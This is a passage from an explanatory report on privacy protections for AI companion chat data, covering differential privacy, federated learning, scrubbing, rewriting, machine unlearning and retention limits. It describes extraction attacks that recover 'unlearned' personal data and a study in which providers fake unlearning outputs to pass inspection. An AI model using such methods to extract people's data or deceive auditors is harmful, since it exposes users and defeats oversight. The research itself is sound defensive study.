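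Chua and colleagues tested both methods by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on Enron emails, treating each sender as one user. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Picking users worked slightly better in most comparisons. With that method, perplexity was 18.6 without noise, 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1. Noise raised perplexity less on a collection of book summaries, from 24.1 to 27.3 at ε = 1.

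The cap matters because some people contribute far more data than others. The median Enron sender had two emails in the training data, and one had 5,049. A high cap requires more noise for everyone, while a low cap discards most of what heavy users wrote. Ganesh and Charles found that a cap at the median worked well when they sampled individual examples. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on two public datasets, and both user-level methods beat the same model without fine-tuning. A companion company could probably teach its model a general conversational style this way.

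User-level differential privacy protects account holders, and Clara has no account. If Ines, her husband and their mother-in-law all mention Clara's diagnosis to the same service, removing it would require removing three users' data, so Clara has a weaker guarantee, closer to 3ε than ε.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma has a billion weights and is the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025). Google trained it on web documents, code and science articles for 100,000 steps, with the batch size and noise level used in the calculation above. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

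A document could enter VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. A short document that appeared seven times would have an ε of 14 by the simple rule. A sequence is an even worse unit for a chat history. At the length estimated earlier for an average ChatGPT user, Ines's history would fill about 800 sequences and have an ε of 1,600, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

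VaultGemma's developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training passages and found no case in which it completed the next 50 from memory. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used a harder test of 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly on the first attempt and 9.8% within five attempts. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9% on the first attempt.

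This result is consistent with the guarantee, which was never meant to cover repeated text. The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count how often each passage appeared in it. In a separate test, 2 of 200 simple prompts produced details that matched real people, but Diwan and colleagues say this does not prove memorisation. The repeated passages matter more for companion apps, because a per-sequence guarantee gives the least protection to a subject that a user keeps repeating, as Ines would if she returned to her relapse every week in much the same words.

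Private training also made VaultGemma less capable. It scored 11.2 on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B, and its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for companies to privately fine-tune Gemma models on their own data with the software library used for VaultGemma. Private fine-tuning protects only the data used at that stage and cannot remove anything the model memorised in pretraining.

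### Federated learning on phone keyboards

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sending their text to the company. The server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone briefly trains the model on the text it holds and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes and starts another round.

The changes still carry information about the text. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) gives the example of logistic regression, a basic kind of classifier, whose gradient is a scaled copy of the input. Cryptography can limit the server to seeing the sum of many phones' changes, but the finished model may still have memorised someone's words. Developers therefore clip each phone's changes and add noise.

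Google uses this combination for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests and corrects words as people type. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google chose user-level privacy because one person can contribute many examples. Gboard's first production model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish, came out in February 2022. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025 every Gboard production language model trained on users' data had a differential privacy guarantee.

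*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked. Phones took part only when they met conditions such as charging and being on an unmetered network, so Google could not pick them at random as DP-SGD requires. Google instead used a related algorithm that adds noise to the running total of all changes, and made each phone wait one to six days before taking part again. Each round used at least 6,500 phones. For the models that rank suggestions in seven languages, ε ranged from 5.13 to 9.56 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applied to each device separately, so someone who typed on both a phone and a tablet had weaker protection.

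Those guarantees depended on having many users. The European Portuguese model had the weakest guarantee, with about 830,000 devices, none of which took part more than seven times in 430 rounds. If a companion app with 50,000 users ran the same number of rounds at the same size, each phone would have to take part about 56 times. The keyboard models also had at most 6.4 million weights, whereas even a small chatbot has hundreds of millions.

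*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system, in which phones encrypt the training text itself and upload it to sealed servers. As in Meta's system, the phone first checks a public log, which here lists the programs allowed to process the text. The servers do all the training and release only models with added noise. Because the text is already on the servers, the program can space out each device's contributions evenly, so it needs less noise. For a Japanese model, the new system gathered text from 17.8 million devices in about six days, while the old one used 8.5 million devices over 38 days.

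Google states these guarantees as ρ, a different measure of the same kind of limit. A standard conversion gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

In a live test, an English model with ρ = 0.215 performed about as well as the production model, which had ρ = 0.641. That is a threefold improvement in ρ, but ε falls only from about 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The attacker's 1% suspicion could rise to 52% with the test model, compared with 98% with the production model.

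Under the old system, the typed text stayed on the phone. The new design sends a copy off the phone, so the user also has to trust the sealed hardware. So far, Daly and colleagues have used the new system for models of up to 10 million weights.

### Why it cannot provide a memory

A personal assistant should remember what its user told it, and differential privacy restricts exactly that. Suppose Ines wants her assistant to learn her building's random four-digit door code by training on her chats. A model that never saw the code would guess it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the trained model gives the right code 90% of the time, the definition requires

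0.9 ≤ e^ε × 0.0001 + δ,

so, with a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln 9,000, or about 9.1. For a random ten-digit phone number, it must be almost 23. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, because reliable recall of one person's secret is the large effect that a small ε forbids.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how well a model learns facts under such a limit. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on AI topics that were too recent for its original training. A model-based checker split each generated article into claims and compared them with the real article. It judged 37.7% of claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% before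 any fine-tuning, so there was no sign that the model trained at ε = 8 had learned anything about these topics.

The private models wrote false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The automatic checker was imperfect, but human reviewers of a sample of the articles also found more unsupported claims from the private model. In further tests, a fact had to appear several times in training before a model learned it, and under stricter privacy budgets the model did not learn it even when it appeared far more often. A companion that relied on this kind of training to remember Ines might confidently get her sister's name wrong.

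The noise also does not protect the chat log. The company needs the original conversations for training and may keep them afterwards, and a thief who copies the database gets them without any noise. Private training also does not stop a model from repeating a saved memory that the system has pasted into its input. A service could truthfully advertise an ε of 1 while running an open message broker like the one behind Chattee Chat.

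A sensible design would train the shared model with user-level differential privacy, or not train it on chats at all, and keep each user's facts in a separate store that only that user can unlock. The assistant could then recall Ines's secrets for her without the shared model's weights exposing them to other users.

### Private retrieval

Some researchers add noise to retrieval instead of training. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds it to the similarity scores that a system uses to choose passages, so the scores reveal less about any one stored item. In one question-answering test with a database of 22,880 entries, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was about 46% without retrieval and 55% with ordinary retrieval.

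| ε | δ | Accuracy with noisy retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 40.4% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 52.3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

At ε = 1 and ε = 10, the noise made results worse with retrieval than without it, presumably because it brought in irrelevant passages. At ε = 100, retrieval helped again, but the formal privacy limit was meaningless because e^100 has 44 digits. A δ of 0.01 is also far too large for this database, since it alone would permit a program to publish about 229 of the entries at random.

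Noisy retrieval makes the most sense when many people search a shared collection, for instance if a support chatbot drew on other customers' past conversations. Ines gains nothing from noise when she searches her own memories, because she is entitled to an exact answer. The noise would not stop a thief or a prompt injection either.

A different technique, private information retrieval, uses cryptography to let someone fetch an item from a server without revealing which one. It could hide which memories Ines's phone looks up, and so what she is talking about. But an index of her whole history is only a few megabytes, so the phone could download all of it and search locally. Private information retrieval is more useful for databases too large to copy.

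### Private usage statistics

Companies also read chats to learn how people use a product. Differential privacy is well suited to this task because a useful statistic should hardly depend on any one person. If each user can change a count by at most one, adding noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough to provide the guarantee. At ε = 1, a count of 5,000 users who discussed alcohol might come out as 4,999 or 5,002.

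Free text is harder to count because the categories can identify someone. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups similar conversations with one differentially private method and extracts keywords from each group with another. A language model then writes the summaries, as Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*. If the model receives only those keywords, writing the summaries uses no extra privacy budget, because further computation on a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with sobriety, but a phrase that only Ines used should not appear in the summaries.

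Urania protects the published summary, but not any readable conversations that the company keeps.

Google has gone further with AI features that run on phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does the analysis inside sealed servers, so Google's analysts see only the noisy result. In an example from a talk published by USENIX, a model labels transcripts of recordings, and the system releases common labels such as "reminder" but withholds a rare one about an alien encounter. The user-level ε for discovering the labels is 1, according to the talk. Google uses sealed servers and differential privacy in this way for its Pixel Recorder app, according to Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*.

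Repeated reports can weaken the protection that a single report provides. If a company publishes new statistics about the same users every week at ε = 1, simply adding the weekly values gives a total ε of 52 after a year. A company that advertises a privacy budget therefore needs to state what period the budget covers and whether it applies to a message, a device or a person.

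## Scrubbing, rewriting, unlearning and keeping less

Differential privacy leaves the training text unchanged and limits what a model can learn from it. A developer can also edit the text before training, try to remove a secret from a model that has already learned it, or keep fewer conversations.

### What scrubbing leaves in a confession

Scrubbing software looks for personal identifiers, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and replaces them with placeholders. In privacy-aware rewriting, a language model rewrites the text, replacing distinctive details with plausible invented ones. The table shows both methods applied to a made-up sentence.

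| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Ines here: I've started drinking again after six sober years, my husband doesn't know, and my sister Clara, who has bipolar disorder, is covering for me. |
| Scrubbed | PERSON here: I've started drinking again after six sober years, my husband doesn't know, and my sister PERSON, who has bipolar disorder, is covering for me. |
| Rewritten | Dana here: I've gone back to smoking after a few years, and a friend is helping me keep it from my partner. |

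The scrubber removed both names but left Ines's secret, "started drinking again", because it is not an identifier. If her husband read the scrubbed sentence, he would probably recognise her from the six years and the sister with bipolar disorder. The rewritten sentence no longer describes Ines, but a chatbot could still learn from it how to answer someone who is hiding a habit.

Scrubbing can also make a model worse at tasks that need personal details. Furukawa and Oprea scrubbed their training chats with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, and the general quality of the model's answers changed little. But when a task called for a name or a date, the model was much more likely to leave a placeholder, so a letter to Ines's doctor might end "Yours sincerely, PERSON".

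### A comparison on medical records

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared these methods on the records of 5,000 invented patients. They added 100 canary records, each ending with a medicine that does not exist, such as "Mabsartinib". The medicine is private information but, like a confession, not an identifier. They split the canaries into five groups of 20, which appeared in the training data 1, 4, 16, 32 and 64 times respectively. They then trained LoRA adapters for two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

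They also tested DP-SGD, at ε = 8 per record, and Goldfish, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss to make it harder for the model to learn a record as an unbroken string. They compared two rewriting prompts: a plain one to paraphrase the text while preserving every medical fact, and a privacy-aware one to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient.

The researchers used perplexity to measure both leakage and usefulness. For a text of n tokens,

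perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If a medicine's name has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2 and the model has a 1 in 16 chance of producing the whole name. A low perplexity on a planted medicine is a sign of memorisation. On records the model has never seen, a low perplexity is desirable, because it means that the model has learned what medical records generally look like.

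They tested each secret by giving the model the record up to the medicine, and separately by asking which medicine the named patient had taken. They also calculated exposure, the measure from *The Secret Sharer*, by ranking each planted name against 6,300 similar names that were not in the data. A name that ranks first has an exposure of 12.62 bits, and random ranking would average about 1.44 bits.

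| Method | Mean exposure, Qwen3.5-4B | Mean exposure, GPT-OSS-20B | Secrets ranked first, Qwen3.5-4B | Secrets ranked first, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 10.76 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 8.90 | 53% | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 4.91 | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 4.03 | 24% | 6% |
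| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing did little to protect the medicines. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B completed a record with the right invented medicine 16% of the time after one exposure to the canary and 99% of the time after 64. With scrubbed records, the figures were 7% and 94%. In one example, the scrubber removed a patient's name, address and social security number but left her date of birth.

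With Goldfish, the success rate on Qwen3.5-4B levelled off at 30–40% however often a canary appeared. Goldfish masks the same tokens in every identical copy, so repetition does not expose the masked ones. But a short secret may have no masked tokens. If each token has a 1 in 4 chance of being masked, this happens to a four-token name about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

DP-SGD kept the chance of producing a planted medicine below 1 in 100 billion, even for canaries with 64 copies. The formal guarantee is far weaker, because the simple rule is to multiply ε by the number of copies, and 64 copies at ε = 8 give a total of 512. DP-SGD also made the model worse at predicting unseen records than most of the other fine-tuned models. Direct fine-tuning gave the best predictions, and privacy-aware rewriting came close.

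Five of the six authors work at OpenAI, which makes both GPT-OSS-20B and the scrubbing tool, as well as GPT-5.5, the best rewriter in the study. The main test assumes an attacker who already has the rest of the patient's record, but someone trying to extract Ines's confession would rarely know the words just before it.

### Why rewriting carries no guarantee

Privacy-aware rewriting depends on the rewriter noticing every detail that matters. After GPT-5.5 rewrote the canaries, most were as safe as if Qwen3.5-4B had never trained on them, but Qwen still produced one that had appeared 16 times in 0.5% of attempts. The rewriter processes each copy separately, so it has more chances to make a mistake with a secret that a user repeats often.

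An invented medicine is also easy to recognise as rare. Zhao and colleagues' prompt told the rewriter to leave common medical information unchanged, which would include a relapse. In one record, GPT-5.5 changed the patient's name, age and address and dropped the invented medicine, but it kept her miscarriage and turned her criminal record into a "history of legal involvement". This is acceptable if nobody can connect the record to her. The risk is greater with chats with an AI companion, where a husband may recognise his wife from an unusual combination of ordinary facts.

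The small rewriter did much worse than GPT-5.5. Companion companies could send chats to a more capable model run by another company, but then that company could read users' confessions too. Using a small model on their own servers would avoid this, but may leave more secrets in the text. Small models can also damage the data. When Qwen3.5-4B summarised one patient's record and then expanded the summary, the new version wrongly said she had lung cancer, kidney failure and a history of domestic violence.

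Other researchers have used statistical tests to detect leakage from artificial text. An audit in *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) found evidence of leakage from rewritten records and from the text of ordinarily fine-tuned models, but not from the text of models trained with DP-SGD. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues studied attackers who see only the text that a fine-tuned model generates. These attackers could tell who was in the training data significantly better than by guessing.

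A company can reduce the uncertainty by planting its own canaries before it rewrites the data, then testing the finished model for them. Zhao and colleagues found that a language model's privacy ratings of the rewritten text closely tracked the leakage they measured later (a correlation of 0.89). Its quality ratings were misleading, because texts it rated higher tended to produce less capable models. Neither canary tests nor privacy ratings cover attacks that nobody has tried, but a differential privacy guarantee does, within the limits of its ε.

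### Removing what a model has learned

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as though certain data, called the forget set, had never been used to train it. Retraining the model without that data guarantees this. Retraining is impractical for a large model trained from scratch, but an AI companion company that trains only a small adapter could retrain it every month, leaving out the data of anyone who had asked for deletion.

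Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. Many reverse the usual training, so that the program changes the weights to increase

(average loss on the forget set) + λR,

where R rewards the model for keeping its performance on a sample of other data, and λ sets how much that counts.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to recover information that a model was trained to unlearn. Suppose a model has memorised a phone number whose next digit is 7. Before unlearning, it gives 7 a probability of 0.9. Unlearning lowers that to one in a million, and the other nine digits share the rest. The model will no longer output 7, but an attacker who picks the least likely digit gets the right one.

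The researchers trained two open models on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then tried five unlearning methods. After one of these, a model gave nonsense when asked for the postcodes it was meant to forget. The researchers still recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information by repeatedly choosing the letter or digit the model rated least likely. The test covered only five people's postcodes, with four questions about each. A model retrained without those people revealed nothing extra under the same attack, so the correct postcodes must have remained in the unlearned model.

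Another method trained the model to reply that it didn't know. When Hu and colleagues restricted its output to possible years, the error score for birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03. Negative preference optimisation resisted these attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the postcodes than random guessing did. All the attacks require token probabilities, as COVA does.

Companies often round a model's weights to save memory before release, and this too can bring back forgotten material. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values, about 0.13 apart. Unlearning may have changed a weight by only 0.02, and, as *QUAIL* (2026) explains, rounding can erase that change. With 8 bits the values are 0.008 apart, so more of the change survives. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found that 8-bit rounding was harmless but that 4-bit rounding restored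 forgotten content in models that had passed tests before rounding. Hu and colleagues recovered much less from rounding alone, so the danger may be smaller for short personal details than for general facts.

Szep and colleagues tested four defences, including unlearning, with the hospital records described earlier. The best one reduced direct memorisation by only about 40%.

### Checking that something is gone

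If Ines asked the chatbot about her relapse after the company said it had removed the memory, a refusal would be weak evidence of removal. The company could have added an instruction or a filter and left the weights unchanged. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a method that lets a provider fake the outputs an inspector expects without changing the model's internal state. The fakes passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. The researchers' own check, which compares the internal activity of the original and altered models, rejected more than 99% of them. To run this check, an inspector would need access to both models, which a regulator might be able to demand but a user could not.

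Even full retraining can reveal what a company removed. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attacker who has the model, or its token probabilities, from before and after a deletion. The attacker uses the differences to reconstruct the deleted text. If a developer published a new version after removing only Ines's chats, those differences would reflect the removal of her chats alone. Removing many users' data in one scheduled update would make her harder to single out.

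Deleting some people's data may also expose other people's. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on text containing 6,523 email addresses and extracted 44 of them. When they removed those 44 and trained again, the new model leaked 20 addresses that had seemed safe. Some of this could be ordinary variation between training runs, but the result is still a reason to repeat extraction tests after each deletion.

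### A part that can be deleted whole

Developers can avoid the problem by never putting a user's data into shared weights. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a three-layer system from Microsoft AI. All users share a fixed base model and a set of adapters trained on subjects such as programming and security. Each user also has a 2–5 megabyte folder containing a small personal adapter and settings that adjust the style and choice of expertise. The company removes Ines from the model by deleting her folder.

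The researchers tested this on two open models with four invented users. To check deletion, they generated answers without loading the user's folder and compared the word frequencies with those of an unpersonalised model. The results matched closely enough in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for the other. Without the folder, both sets of answers come from the same model, so the mismatches are probably random variation, as the researchers say. For the same reason, matches are expected and are little evidence of privacy. The protection comes from the rule that personal data never enters the shared layers, and it lasts only as long as the company follows that rule.

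The invented users differed mainly in their interests and style, so the test does not show that a folder can hold a life story. The researchers also warn that the design cannot be added to a model that has already been trained on users' data, and that a thief could load a stolen folder into a copy of the same open model. The company would have to encrypt the folders and delete both their backups and the chat log it made them from.

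*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* presents a system whose only personal part is the eight numbers discussed earlier, which take up 16 bytes. On Llama-2-7B, it beat eight alternatives on all 12 measures across six personalisation tasks, including predicting how someone would rate a product. The researchers did not test whether deleting the numbers removed every trace of a user. The shared components learned from one group of users before the researchers personalised the system for others. If someone in the first group deleted their eight numbers, the shared components would retain what they had learned from that person.

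Saved text needs separable parts too, because later messages repeat earlier ones. Suppose Ines deletes her confession but leaves the chatbot's reply, "Six years is a long time, and a relapse doesn't erase it." Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes recording which messages the model had in its input when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message then also deletes every reply that used it, directly or through other replies.

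If every reply draws on the one before, this rule deletes the rest of the conversation. To make fewer replies depend on any one message, Ohrimenko's system gives the model only the five most relevant earlier messages. In tests, the system deleted most of the targeted information and could still answer questions about the rest. Strict deletion would be more reliable than the product controls that Jarin and colleagues found inadequate, but a user might lose harmless replies along with the secret.

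### Expiry dates as a security measure

A company cannot leak a conversation it has fully deleted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a companion service has a 2% chance of a breach each year and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one breach in 20 years is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If the service keeps everything, Ines's March confession faces that whole risk. If the service deletes each message after 90 days, the chance that a breach occurs while it still has the confession is

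1 − 0.98^(90/365) ≈ 0.5%.

The company is just as likely to have a breach, but the thief gets much less. A theft after ten years would expose three months of Ines's conversations instead of all ten years. The same limit would reduce what a bankrupt company could sell and what a court could order it to produce.

The calculation assumes that the thief copies the data once and leaves. Someone who stays in the network for a year could copy each message before it expires. A preservation order can also suspend deletion, as it did for ChatGPT. The limit has to cover backups, embeddings, reviewed chats and saved memories, because a saved memory such as "Relapsed in March after six years" still exposes the user after the chat log expires.

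Companies can also store less in the first place. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measures how much personal detail a prompt can lose while a model still answers it properly. In one set of results for medical exam questions, 89% of 976 details could be removed and another 2% made vaguer. Exam questions have one right answer and are often multiple choice, so they may need much less detail than a conversation about someone's marriage.

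A sensible default would be to store information about health, sexuality, finances and other sensitive subjects only when the user asks. OpenAI had a similar stated policy, but Dash and colleagues still found such information among ChatGPT's saved memories, so something other than the model's own judgement needs to enforce the rule. The service could hold a proposed sensitive memory for a day and discard it unless the user approves it. Temporary chats also let users keep a subject out of memory, provided the service deletes the text soon afterwards.

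### What a companion loses by forgetting

People who use companions often want to be remembered. If Ines's companion forgot her relapse after 90 days, it might congratulate her on six sober years, or suggest wine for her birthday. She would have to tell it about the relapse again, which could be painful and would create a new copy of the information. It could also be dangerous for a companion to forget that someone had been suicidal.

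Some personalisation needs little history. In a news-sorting task, a model with no personalisation was 78.3% accurate, while the eight-number system reached 80.6% with one past record per user and 82.2% with the full history. On a measure that gives rare categories equal weight, one record provided only about a quarter of the full history's benefit. Neither result is much evidence about friendship, where a shared past is part of what people value.

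A service could let the chat log expire by default and keep a short list of memories that the user has approved, each with its own expiry date. Ines might keep "Don't suggest alcohol" permanently and let the reason expire. She would lose the exact words of old conversations, which some users treasure, so the service should let her save those on her own device or encrypt them with a key that only she holds. A thief could read a short list faster than a long log, but the list doesn't have to include her worst night, Clara's diagnosis or what her husband doesn't know.
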